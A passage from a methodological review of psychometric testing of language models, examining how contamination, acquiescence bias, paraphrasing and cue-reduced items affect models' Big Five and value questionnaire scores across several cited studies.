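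To find out what the component tracks, three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties. Items about inner life, such as feelings and sensations, correlated more positively with the component, and items that would make a person look good correlated more negatively. In a joint analysis, the standardized coefficients were 0.23 for inner life and −0.41 for social desirability. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore interpret the component partly as a model's readiness to attribute experiences to itself, and call it the "Pinocchio dimension". All six ratings together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items correlated with the component.

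Part of the remainder is probably a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, a questionnaire on sensitivity to reward and punishment. In its published form, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me", the reverse of the usual order. A model that agrees with most statements would therefore give low numbers on this questionnaire and high numbers on most others. The item with the most negative correlation, "How I dress is important to me" (−0.82), is a filler that doesn't count towards any score. If Plisiecki and colleagues kept the published answer scale, as their description of the prompts suggests, it is hard to see why this item would correlate with the component except through the tendency to agree.

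The two interpretations overlap. A model trained not to claim a human life might reject both "I like to go to parties" and "I prefer to stay at home", because it does neither. The forward–reverse comparison would count this as response bias, although the model is reacting to the items' content. Some models accept such statements more readily than others, which could be one reason the bias runs in both directions. Scores on the component also varied widely among models from the same company. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all 50 models.

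Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical human. The models then agreed with one another much more, and the typical variance of an item fell by about 61%. So the models have fairly similar ideas of how people answer these questionnaires, but they don't all answer that way unless they are told to.

### What this means for contamination

The scoring key seems to be a similar case. Han and colleagues found that models can apply it on request. But most of the 56 models can't have been using it consistently when they were only asked to answer. If they had, the two halves of each scale would have agreed.

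This counts against one version of the claim that contamination drives trait scores. If one model scores higher than another on extraversion, response bias is a more likely explanation than different exposure to the Big Five Inventory. Changing the proportion of reverse-keyed items can then change which model looks more extraverted. A researcher could make a model's profile look quite different by using only forward-keyed or only reverse-keyed items.

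The study of 56 models doesn't rule out that training has taught them all a similar, flattering profile. Its percentages describe differences between models, and a profile that every model shares creates no differences. Suppose that two models both have a conscientiousness level of 4.2, with biases of +0.5 and −0.5:

| | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items, after reversal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
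| Model A | 4.7 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Model B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

Bias accounts for all the variation between these models, yet each scores as very conscientious on both the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed halves of the scale. This fits Salecha and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's scores still moved towards the desirable end, though by less, when every item was reverse-keyed. The same answers can therefore contain both a desirable profile and a response bias, and a balanced inventory largely removes the bias from the average without removing the profile.

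The findings are also weakest for the models most likely to know the tests. On the study's measure of bias, where the average person scored 0.09, the proprietary models averaged 0.23 and the open ones 0.48. Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 gave noticeably different profiles on the two halves, but they came closer to passing the test than most open models. Greater exposure to the inventories or better reading could explain this. The researchers also tested the proprietary models only with one item per chat, the condition in which Salecha and colleagues found the least flattering answers. A frontier model that sees the whole inventory might apply the key more consistently.

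One result suggests that exposure makes answers more consistent. The bias averaged 0.30 on the personality scales and 0.51 on the risk instruments, and the researchers suggest this is because training data contains more about personality tests and how people answer them. The comparison is rough, because some of the risk instruments are choices between gambles rather than statements to rate. If they are right, contamination would make a model's personality scores look more like a real trait.

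Comparing the scores with behaviour doesn't separate these explanations. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) had 11 models fill in questionnaires and then, in the same conversation, do tasks on risk-taking, honesty, implicit bias and sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions). Three of the 88 correlations between Big Five traits and behaviour were statistically significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance. Two of the three were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Scores that reflected response bias or a profile learned from textbooks would fail to predict behaviour. Even a genuine trait might have been hard to detect, because broad traits predict specific behaviour weakly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

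Models can have stable differences even when their response bias is large. *Machine individuality* (2026) examined models' ratings of words on 14 properties, such as morality and emotional arousal, and separated a general lean towards high or low ratings from reactions to particular words. Depending on the property, 4.8% to 34.0% of the variation was specific to the combination of model and word, and could not be explained by a general lean or by the meaning that all the models shared.

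## Reworded items

Comparing forward-keyed with reverse-keyed items shows how far a model's answers follow the content of the statements, but the statements all come from published tests. In 2022 Miotto and colleagues suggested rephrasing the items so that models couldn't rely on text they had seen. This is the simplest control for contamination. The researcher rewords each item, keeps its meaning and scoring key, and checks whether the score changes.

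### What a change of words can show

If a model gives "is talkative" a 4 and "has a lot to say" a 2, the exact words seem to matter, since the two statements mean almost the same thing. We would expect this if the model had learned a typical answer to the well-known test item "is talkative". If the model gives both a 4, its answer probably doesn't depend on having seen that phrase.

A model that gives equal answers to an item and its paraphrase may still have recognized the trait. "Has a lot to say" is obviously about extraversion too, and a paraphrase that wasn't would have lost the item's meaning. A model can still work out from a good paraphrase which trait the item measures, which answer raises the score and which answer looks good. This fits the check by Salecha and colleagues, in which GPT-4's scores also moved towards the desirable end with paraphrased items. Hiding the trait takes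 a different kind of rewriting, which loses some of the original meaning.

Unequal answers are hard to interpret too, because models react to trivial changes in wording. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), models answered 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Their answers sometimes depended on whether "God" was capitalized or "organisation" had the American spelling. A researcher therefore has to know how much answers vary between paraphrases before interpreting a difference between a paraphrase and the original.

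### Five inventories reworded by GPT-4o

Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reworded test items to deal with contamination. GPT-4o restructured the items of five inventories with 10 to 100 items each, including the Big Five Inventory and the HEXACO. The researchers then used a small embedding model to measure the cosine similarity between each new item and its source. If the similarity was below 0.7, they reworked the item under human supervision. Five models (GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and three small Llama models) answered the reworded items in random order, ten at a time, over 100 runs.

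The models generally scored high on agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness and low on neuroticism. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that each model has a distinct personality profile. But they report no scores for the original items, so it's impossible to tell whether the rewording changed anything. Matching scores on the original items would mean either that contamination had no effect or that the rewording failed to remove it.

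The missing comparison also makes the differences between inventories hard to explain. Llama 3.1's neuroticism score was 3.4 on the reworded Big Five Inventory and 1.6 on the reworded Mini-IPIP, a 20-item test from Goldberg's pool. GPT-4's conscientiousness score was 4.3 on the first and 3.4 on the second. Models may score differently on the two inventories even with the original wording, or GPT-4o may have reworded one more heavily than the other.

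GPT-4o was also a doubtful choice for rewriting the items, because Han and colleagues found that it could link an item to a version of the Big Five Inventory and to extraversion. A model trained on many inventories may replace one published phrase with another, or with a typical expression of the trait it recognizes. Two of the five models tested came from the same company as GPT-4o and may have been trained on much of the same text.

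The similarity threshold is also a problem because it sets a minimum but no maximum. An item that changes one minor word passes easily, while a good paraphrase with entirely different words may fail. A similarity of 0.7 doesn't show that an item differs much from its source, since GPT-5's mostly near-identical reproductions of the Big Five Inventory averaged 0.67 in the experiment by Han and colleagues (possibly with a different embedding model). It also doesn't guarantee the same meaning, because statements with opposite meanings can score as similar when they share a topic.

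Even a perfect rewording would probably not have hidden that this was a personality test. The models received ten items at a time, and Salecha and colleagues had found that GPT-4 could usually recognize a personality survey from five.

### A hundred paraphrasings and 250 orders

Other researchers have used paraphrases to test how stable the scores are. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests on models, describes an early check by Huang and colleagues that covered 2,500 combinations of instructions, item versions, languages, answer labels and item orders. The largest study focused on stability is PERSIST, described in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) and presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. According to the abstract, it covered 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters.

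The models answered the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory and the 27 items of the Short Dark Triad one at a time, and in most experiments their earlier answers remained in the input. The researchers shuffled the items into 250 orders. In a separate experiment, they used 100 paraphrases of each item, which the model Qwen3 235B wrote and two of the researchers checked and improved. They switched off the randomness in the output for these experiments, so any change in a model's answer had to come from a change in its input.

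The main measure was the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same item across runs. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had values above 0.3 on the five-point scale, and smaller models generally varied more. A model that answers 4 in 90% of runs and 5 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the answers to eight such items vary independently, the trait score for an eight-item scale has a standard deviation of 0.3 / √8, or about 0.11. If all eight answers rise and fall together, it stays at 0.3. Tosato and colleagues call this instability substantial, and it may be for an application that needs predictable behaviour, but the variation is much smaller than the 0.82 points by which GPT-4's scores moved in the study by Salecha and colleagues.

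In the 19 models below 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing the items changed answers about as much as reordering them. In the four larger models (two Llama 3.1 models, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 235B), paraphrasing caused significantly more variation than reordering. Memory of the original wording could explain this. A model that has learned an answer to a familiar sentence would give that answer in any order, but its answers would vary more when the sentence was reworded. This would also match the finding by Han and colleagues that recall tends to rise with size within a model family.

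A simpler explanation is that the paraphrases differ in meaning and the larger models respond to the differences. The versions of "is talkative" include "has a tendency to talk extensively" and "is often chatting". A lecturer who speaks for two hours but avoids small talk would agree with the first and not the second. One of the four larger models had also written the paraphrases. The published tests compare how much answers vary, but checking for contamination requires comparing the average score from the original wording with the average from the paraphrases.

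Tosato and colleagues also wrote versions of both inventories for language models, because many items assume a human life. The adapted items were about as unstable as the originals (*p* = 0.286 for the difference). The models were less certain of their answers to the adapted items, as measured by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability a model gives its answer. So asking a chatbot about feelings it may not have doesn't fully explain the instability.

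The adapted items are a poor control for contamination, though. Nine of the 44 Big Five items are unchanged, among them "is talkative" and six of the nine conscientiousness items. Others have changed so much that they may measure something else:

| Original item | Trait | Version for models |
|---|---|---|
| "Worries a lot" | Neuroticism | "Focuses on potential problems" |
| "Is generally trusting" | Agreeableness | "Tends to accept premises without question" |
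| "Can be tense" | Neuroticism | "Can be rigid" |

An assistant that reviews computer code should focus on potential problems, so a careful model might agree with an item about doing so and get a higher neuroticism score. Trusting people is usually a virtue, but accepting premises without question is a fault in an assistant, so rewording a trust item in this way reverses which answer is more desirable. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that the adapted versions can't match the originals' construct validity and present them as a preliminary check.

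Better-adapted items may not be enough either. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, found that Big Five items adapted for models could reach sufficient content validity (adequate coverage of the trait they are meant to measure), while the original human items could not. When they gave the best of five candidate inventories to 244 models, the answers still didn't separate into five traits. Four of the traits practically merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92.

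### Original and paraphrase side by side

*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, June 2026) compared original and paraphrased items in a single experiment. It gave the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad to 13 small open models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters). Each item appeared in its original wording and in four of the paraphrases from PERSIST. The researchers also used five versions of the instructions, five sets of answer symbols (such as 1–5 or A–E) and five fictional people for the models to play, each described in five ways.

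They recorded the probability that a model gave to every answer option and compared prompts with the Wasserstein distance. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. For a five-point scale,

$$W_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left| F(k) - G(k) \right|$$

where $F(k)$ and $G(k)$ are the probabilities of an answer of *k* or lower under the two prompts. If a model always answers 4 under one prompt and is equally likely to answer 4 or 5 under the other, the distance is 0.5. If it always answers 5 under the second prompt, the distance is 1.

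On the Big Five Inventory, two prompts with the same intended meaning gave distributions that were on average 0.50 to 1.05 points apart, depending on the model. In most models, the instructions and answer symbols caused more of this difference than the item wording did. Unlike the smaller Qwen3 models, Qwen3-14B was sensitive to item wording. Low sensitivity to one part of the prompt isn't always a good sign, since the smallest Llama and Qwen models hardly reacted to the person they were supposed to play, while their answers shifted strongly with the answer symbols (Llama) or the instructions (Qwen).

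These results suggest that a researcher who rewords the items but keeps a single instruction and a single set of symbols has controlled a relatively minor influence. They are weaker evidence about memory, because Schwager and colleagues tested only small models, which are the least likely to have memorized the inventories, and had them play other people. The study also has no human comparison. Its analysis treats the original as one of five equivalent wordings, which make ten pairs. If a model remembers the original, the distances in the four pairs that include it should be larger than those in the other six. Testing this would require no new experiments.

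### A design that could find memory

Research on ability tests offers a better method. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed answers to four sets of questions that have right answers, such as school mathematics problems. The three versions of each set were the published questions, paraphrases of them, and newly generated questions. The data covered 47 public models and 74 models whose contamination was known because researchers had deliberately trained most of them on test questions.

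Models trained on the published questions did better on those than on the paraphrases, and the gap was 18.7 percentage points larger than in the clean models they were built from. In two models trained only on legitimate practice material, the gap was 1.2 points smaller than in the clean models, close to no difference. The comparison with clean models was essential because paraphrasing made the questions harder on one of the four tests. Even the clean models scored about 21 points lower on those paraphrases, so without this baseline every model would have looked contaminated.

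Comparing scores on original and paraphrased questions missed models that had trained on the paraphrases. Those models did slightly worse on the originals, so they appeared uncontaminated. Xiao and Cheng detected them only by comparing paraphrases with new questions, where the gap was 33.4 points. A model trained on a lightly reworded personality item from a website could escape detection in the same way.

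The same model should answer the original items, several paraphrases of each, and new items that measure the same trait without rewording any existing one. The new items should stay offline until the test. No model is known to be free of exposure to the Big Five Inventory, so people have to provide the baseline for whether the paraphrases keep the original meaning. One group should answer the originals and the paraphrases some weeks apart. Another should answer the originals twice, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. If the first group's two sets of answers agree about as well as the second group's, and the average scores for the originals and paraphrases match, the rewording has kept the meaning for people.

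Let *O*, *P* and *N* be the average trait scores on original, paraphrased and new items, with a subscript for models or humans. The effect of the published wording is then

$$E_{\text{wording}} = (O_m - P_m) - (O_h - P_h)$$

and the effect of moving to unfamiliar items is

$$E_{\text{new}} = (P_m - N_m) - (P_h - N_h)$$

The next table applies this to invented conscientiousness scores for four models that all score 4.4 on the original inventory.

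| Respondent | Original | Paraphrased | New | Wording effect | New-item effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | | |
| Model A | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Model B | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Model C | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Model D | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Model B's high score depends on the published wording, as expected if it had memorized the inventory. Model C keeps its high score when the words change but loses it on the new items. It may have seen reworded versions or recognized the original items from the paraphrases. Or the new items may cover a different side of conscientiousness, such as punctuality, on which the model would score lower anyway.

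Model D has the same wording effect as Model B, so paraphrases alone would not distinguish them. But Model D's new items agree with the originals, so its effect probably comes from the paraphrases themselves, which may mean something different to the model than to people. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) expressed the same test items in three ways and reports that models and people differed significantly in how they understood the items' core meaning.

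Model A scores 0.8 above people on all three sets and shows no sign of depending on published text. It may have a consistent tendency that would also appear in its ordinary work, or it may detect that every item is about conscientiousness and choose the attractive answer each time. Further rewording can't show which explanation is right, because every faithful paraphrase leaves the trait just as easy to detect.

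## Items rewritten to hide the trait they measure

To make the trait behind an item harder to see, a researcher has to describe something a person with that trait might do instead of naming the trait. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this with 84 published items in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*. They belong to the Seoul National University group that tested 21 models' knowledge of four inventories. The paper first appeared in September 2025, and the researchers have since revised it heavily.

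One group of researchers argues that models' questionnaire scores look consistent mainly because the items make it obvious which trait they measure, and that the scores are a poor guide to how models reply to users. To test this, they gave the Big Five Inventory (44-item and 10-item versions) and the Portrait Values Questionnaire (40-item and 21-item versions) to eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, GPT-OSS, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. They then built a second profile of each model from its replies to real questions.

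### Replies that people had rated

The second profile uses 520 replies to 104 real queries from *Value Portrait*, which Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built to measure models' values. Some queries are messages people sent to chatbots. Others come from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and from letters to the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each query.

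The researchers didn't label the replies by reading them, because such labels had proved unreliable. When they asked people how close the texts in two existing datasets were to their own thoughts, the answers supported the value label for only 5% of the items in one dataset and 10% in the other. They also asked GPT-4o for replies that express a particular value, and only 11.25% matched it.

Instead, they recruited 681 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. About 46 people rated each reply from 1 to 6 on how similar it was to their own thoughts. Participants filled in the short versions of the two questionnaires afterwards, so that the questions wouldn't influence their ratings. For each reply, the researchers correlated the ratings with the raters' scores on ten values and five traits. A reply counted as a measure of agreeableness, for example, if more agreeable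 people tended to rate it as closer to their own thinking, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

This method ties each reply to what people are actually like, but it also produces some false labels. Song and colleagues tested 7,800 correlations between 520 replies and 15 constructs. With 46 raters, a positive correlation of 0.3 or more occurs by chance about 2% of the time, so they would have assigned about 170 labels even if no reply were related to any construct. They used 514 positive labels, so up to a third of these may be false, which would make any profile based on them less accurate.

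Han, Choi and colleagues had 44 models rate the replies as the participants had done. Song and colleagues instead used the probability that a model assigns to each reply given the query, which is closer to behaviour than a rating. To score a construct, they averaged the log probabilities of the replies labelled with it, first within each query and then across queries. A model gets a high benevolence score if it assigns high probability to replies that benevolent people like.

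A reply's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.2, a reply of 100 tokens scores −161 and one of 125 tokens scores −201. The larger Qwen 2.5 model's scores ranged from −162 for benevolence to −205 for hedonism, so a modest difference in length could account for the whole range. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the average log probability per token.

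### How well the two profiles agree

Questionnaire scores and log-probabilities are on different scales, so Song and colleagues compared how each method ranked a model's values or traits. The table gives the average rank correlation across the eight models.

| Profiles compared | Whole replies | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| Values: 40-item and 21-item questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Values: replies and 40-item questionnaire | 0.31 | −0.04 |
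| Values: replies and 21-item questionnaire | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Big Five: 44-item and 10-item inventories | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Big Five: replies and 44-item inventory | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Big Five: replies and 10-item inventory | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Scores from different questionnaires match each other much more closely than they match the models' replies (*p* < 0.001). Results vary widely between models, and for the Big Five, the correlation between replies and the 44-item inventory is 0.90 in the larger Qwen 3 model and −0.50 in the larger Gemma 3 model. This correlation is unstable because it compares the order of only five traits, and swapping two neighbouring traits lowers it from 1 to 0.9.

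The size of the gap depends partly on the quality of the reply-based profile. The long and short questionnaires share a format and much of their content, so they would agree even if both measured the wrong thing. The reply-based profile uses fixed replies written by GPT-4o, which other models may hardly ever produce. Song and colleagues tested this by sampling ten replies from each model to every query and ranking them by probability together with the five fixed ones. For both Gemma models, the most probable fixed reply had a median rank of 11 out of 15, so for at least half of the queries, all ten of the model's own replies were more probable than any of the five used to score it. For the GPT-OSS models, the median rank was 1.

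### Do items for the same trait get similar answers?

Rankings compare averages, but Song and colleagues also checked whether a model gives similar answers to items that measure the same trait. They used eta-squared, the share of variation that lies between groups, which Chen and colleagues calculated for political views. Here, each group is the set of items for one construct.

Suppose a model scores 5 and 4 on two conscientiousness items and 2 and 1 on two neuroticism items. The overall average is 3, and the squared distances from it add up to 10. The trait averages are 4.5 and 1.5, each 1.5 away from 3. If every item scored exactly its trait's average, the squared distances would add up to 4 × 1.5² = 9, so eta-squared is 9/10, or 0.9. If the model had scored 5 and 1 on one trait and 4 and 2 on the other, both traits would average 3 and eta-squared would be 0.

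Eta-squared is higher by chance when there are few items per construct. With *K* constructs and *N* items, random answers give an average eta-squared of (*K* − 1)/(*N* − 1), which is 0.09 for the 44 Big Five items and 0.23 for the 40 value items. The eight models averaged 0.49 on the Big Five items and 0.53 on the value items. In the reply-based scores, eta-squared was 0.02 for traits and 0.04 for values, no higher than chance.

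Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the stable dispositions in the questionnaires may not exist. But they also applied the measure to people. They used half of the human raters to label the replies and calculated eta-squared from the other half's average ratings. For values, it was 0.084, against 0.023 with no structure, so the replies do reflect people's values to some extent. For the Big Five, it was 0.032 against 0.018, which was not significant. The replies can't be expected to show Big Five structure in models if they don't show it in people, and so the evidence against stable traits is much weaker than the evidence against stable values. (Even for values, a person rating a reply and a model producing one are doing different things.)

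### Models told to be old, young, left-wing or right-wing

Seven of the models were then told to take the value questionnaires and the reply test as members of eight groups, such as women or people over 80. Song and colleagues measured how each instruction changed a model's ten values and used cosine similarity to compare the changes with real differences among 37,398 respondents to the European Social Survey. A cosine similarity of 1 means the model's values moved in exactly the direction in which the group differs from the average person, and −1 means they moved in the opposite direction.

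| Group | 40-item questionnaire | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Below university | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University or above | 0.11 | 0.35 |

On the questionnaire, 62 of the 80 shifts had the right sign. In the replies, 40 did, the number expected by chance. The researchers conclude that questionnaires may overestimate how well models simulate social groups, which would fit models answering from a textbook picture of each group.

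In the column for replies, though, the figures for men and women are almost equal and opposite, as are those for right and left and for the two levels of education. Men and women together make up the whole survey, so their differences from its average must point in opposite directions. If a model's replies shifted the same way whatever group it was told to belong to, one figure in each pair would be about as negative as the other is positive. So the models may have responded mostly to being told to "think, behave, and talk accordingly" and only a little to the particular group. Comparing the male version of a model directly with the female one would cancel out such a shared shift.

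An earlier version of the paper includes a similarly puzzling result. Nine models rated the Value Portrait replies while playing heroes (including Harry Potter and Gandhi) and villains (including Lord Voldemort and Hitler). On the questionnaires, the villains scored higher on power and achievement, as expected. On the replies, the heroes scored higher on every construct, including power and neuroticism. The researchers think the models couldn't tell which replies suited a villain. It's also possible that the models played the villains well, because a villain might reject nearly everything GPT-4o writes.

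### Recognizing the trait

To explain why questionnaires produce such consistent answers, Song and colleagues tested whether models can tell what an item measures. They showed seven of the models an item with the name and definition of one construct and asked whether the item measures it. The average F1 was 0.83 on the 44-item Big Five Inventory, 0.80 on the short version, 0.72 on the 21 value items and 0.69 on the 40 value items. On the Value Portrait replies it was 0.09.

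A model that always said yes would get an F1 of about 0.33 on the 44 Big Five items and 0.12 on the replies, so the models did worse on the replies than if they had always said yes. This doesn't necessarily mean that the replies hide their trait well. Each reply's label comes from a correlation among 46 raters, and where that correlation is accidental or has an indirect cause, even a perfect reader would not find the trait in the text.

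A sentence encoder (a small embedding model) can identify what most of the original items measure. When it matched each item to the construct definition with the most similar vector, it sorted 77% to 81% of the items in the four questionnaires correctly. For the replies, it was right 11% of the time with ten values to choose from and 26% with five traits, which is close to guessing. Four other encoders gave the same pattern. An encoder only compares texts, so the information it uses must be in the wording of the items and the definitions.

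The earlier version of the paper looked at whether models answer items more consistently when they recognize the value being measured. Models recognized tradition in only 55% of its items on the 40-item questionnaire, the lowest figure for any value, and they also answered the tradition items least consistently. Stimulation was an exception, because models always recognized it but answered its two items on the short questionnaire in opposite ways. One item mentions taking risks, and the researchers suspect that safety training made the models cautious about it.

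### Eighty-four cue-reduced items

These comparisons use texts that differ in much more than transparency. Song and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment, in which they rewrote all 44 Big Five items and all 40 value items to remove obvious references to what each item measures. They kept the answer scale and the direction of scoring the same. They call the rewritten items cue-reduced, because an item that gave no sign of its trait could not measure it.

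| Original item | Construct | Cue-reduced item |
|---|---|---|
| "Is talkative" | Extraversion | "Keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say" |
| "Is reserved" | Extraversion (reverse-keyed) | "Lets others do most of the talking at gatherings" |
| "Does a thorough job" | Conscientiousness | "Reads a document down to the last page before signing off on it" |
| "Remains calm in tense situations" | Neuroticism (reverse-keyed) | "Was the one giving directions when the fire alarm went off" |
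| "Has few artistic interests" | Openness (reverse-keyed) | "Walks past the gallery to get to the food court" |
| "It is important to them to be rich" | Power | "It matters to them that their bank balance keeps growing year after year" |

The rewriting hid the constructs from the encoder much better than from the models. On the Big Five items, the encoder's success rate fell from 77% to 48%, and the models' F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.68. On the value items, the encoder's success rate fell from 78% to 43%, and the models' F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.63. The F1 averages include the eighth model, so they differ slightly from the earlier ones. Anyone who knows what extraversion is can see that a person who keeps conversations going is highly extraverted.

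The eight models then answered the new items in the same way as the old ones.

| Questionnaire | Eta-squared, original | Eta-squared, cue-reduced | Chance level | *p* for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five, 44 items | 0.492 | 0.241 | 0.093 | 0.004 |
| Values, 40 items | 0.526 | 0.432 | 0.231 | 0.078 |

The Big Five items lost about 63% of their above-chance structure, and the value items lost about a third. The *p*-values come from a test that flips the sign of each model's change in all 256 combinations and counts how many give an average fall at least as large. A value of 0.004 is 1 in 256, so eta-squared fell in every model on the Big Five items. On the value items, it fell in five models and rose in three. Seven of the eight models had more structure than chance would explain with the original Big Five items, but only four did with the cue-reduced items.

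Recognition and structure both fell more for the Big Five questionnaire than for the values one. That fits the researchers' explanation, but two questionnaires are too few to establish a relationship.

### Could the new items simply be worse?

Eta-squared also falls when items measure their trait badly. If answers are the sum of a trait level and an item-specific remainder, the variance of the remainder must roughly triple for eta-squared to fall from 0.49 to 0.24. The cue-reduced items could cause such an increase because they describe particular events. Whether somebody gave directions during a fire alarm depends on their job and on whether there was ever an alarm, and people may walk past a gallery because they are hungry. Some value items also changed in meaning. The item about wanting a country to be safe now describes someone who wants to spend more on the army and the police, which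 a security-minded pacifist would reject.

Only people's answers could show how much of the fall in eta-squared comes from the rewritten items themselves, and Song and colleagues report none for the cue-reduced items. They also don't say who wrote those items. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) instead reports keeping the tests' exact phrasing and format to limit measurement error, which also leaves it easy to see which trait each item measures. A few hundred volunteers could answer both versions to check the rewritten items. If the volunteers' eta-squared also halved, the models' result would reflect the items more than the models.

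Two results suggest that the new items are not just noise. The old and new versions ranked a model's values and traits similarly, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.65, not far below the agreement between long and short questionnaires. Agreement with the reply-based profile also rose, from 0.31 to 0.42 for values and from 0.26 to 0.46 for the Big Five, whereas random noise should have lowered it. The rise may simply reflect that the new items, like many of the queries, describe concrete situations, and the agreement for values vanished when the researchers scored replies per token. Still, the rise is the best evidence that hiding the trait made the questionnaires more informative about behaviour.

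### Before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning might teach models to give approved answers to items they recognize. Song and colleagues tested this on four models whose base and tuned versions are both public. Base models don't reliably answer questionnaires, so the researchers read each model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the numbered options. The resulting figures can't be compared directly with those in the main experiment.

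Tuning raised the questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and agreeableness in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points. In the replies, the corresponding scores rose seven times and fell five times, and the average change was zero. Tuning changed the replies in much the same way in all four models, but those changes didn't resemble the ones in the questionnaires.

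The next table gives eta-squared, averaged over the four pairs, for both versions of the items.

| Items | Base model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values, original | 0.417 | 0.613 | +0.196 |
| Values, cue-reduced | 0.453 | 0.447 | −0.006 |
| Big Five, original | 0.379 | 0.361 | −0.018 |
| Big Five, cue-reduced | 0.192 | 0.163 | −0.029 |

For values, tuning made the answers more consistent only when the wording made it obvious what the items measured. The gain was larger on the original items than on the rewritten ones in all four pairs (*p* = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with four pairs). For the Big Five, tuning had no consistent effect on either version.

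### Obvious wording or remembered wording

Rewriting the items removed both their transparent wording and their published wording, so either change could explain a fall in eta-squared. Other results favour transparency as the explanation. The encoder results show that wording alone is enough to identify most items, and open models recalled little of the published text in the experiment with 21 models.

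A base model and its tuned version share the same pre-training text, so any memory of the value questionnaire should already be in the base model. Yet the base models answered the original value items no more consistently than the rewritten ones. Only the tuned models answered the original items more consistently, which suggests that they learned during tuning a way of responding to statements that openly mention helping others or treating people equally.

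For the Big Five, by contrast, the original items had an advantage before tuning. The base models' eta-squared was twice as high on them as on the cue-reduced items. Memory of the inventory could explain this, but so could original items that make the trait obvious or new items that are poorly written. The Big Five Inventory has by far the most citations of the four questionnaires that Han, Song and colleagues tested, so memory is a more plausible explanation for it than for the value questionnaire.

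Testing a third version of the items, plain paraphrases, would help to separate these causes, because paraphrases change the published wording but leave the trait obvious. Tosato and colleagues have already produced a hundred per item for the Big Five Inventory. If the models' eta-squared stayed near 0.49 on the paraphrases and fell only on the cue-reduced items, memory of the exact wording could not be the reason for the fall. An equal fall on the paraphrases would rule out transparency as the reason.

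## Items written new for models

Items written from scratch avoid a weakness of rewritten items, which all derive from sentences the model may have read. If an item did not exist when developers collected a model's training data, the model can't recall its wording or its place in a scoring key. But any competent reader can see that an invented item such as "Gets the whole carriage chatting on a delayed train" is about extraversion, so new items do little to prevent a model from recognizing the construct. Once published, they may also enter the training data of later models.

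### Scenarios grown from published items

Popa and colleagues measured the Dark Triad with the TRAIT benchmark, which has 8,000 items that Lee and colleagues created for language models. The items are only partly new, because Lee's team started from the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory and the 27 of the Short Dark Triad. The team then used GPT-4 for most of the writing.

| Stage | What the researchers did | Example |
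|---|---|---|
| Published items | Took all 71 statements from the two inventories | "I'm outgoing and sociable" |
| Descriptions | Had GPT-4 expand them into 1,600 more specific descriptions covering the eight traits | "I prefer sociable hobbies to quiet, solitary ones" |
| Scenarios | For each description, drew 20 everyday situations at random from a large database of common-sense knowledge, then had GPT-4 pick the five most relevant and write a question around each | A user walks to clear their mind, finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do |
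| Options | Added two answers typical of someone high on the trait and two typical of someone low on it | Keep the social walks, or invite a friend to a mindfulness class; walk alone, or take up a quiet hobby |

The last two stages change the task as well as the wording. The model advises a user instead of describing itself. Chatbots routinely give advice, so an answer is at least a small sample of relevant behaviour.

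Lee and colleagues compared TRAIT with the original inventories on eight models, most of them small. They told each model to be high or low on a trait and checked whether its score moved in that direction. They also counted refusals and varied the instructions, option order and item wording to see how often the answers changed.

| Measure | Big Five Inventory | TRAIT, Big Five | Short Dark Triad | TRAIT, Dark Triad |
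|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score moved as instructed | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Refusals when answering freely | 53.9% | 3.1% | 45.7% | 3.3% |
| Answers changed with option order | 62.0% | 33.5% | 66.5% | 28.2% |
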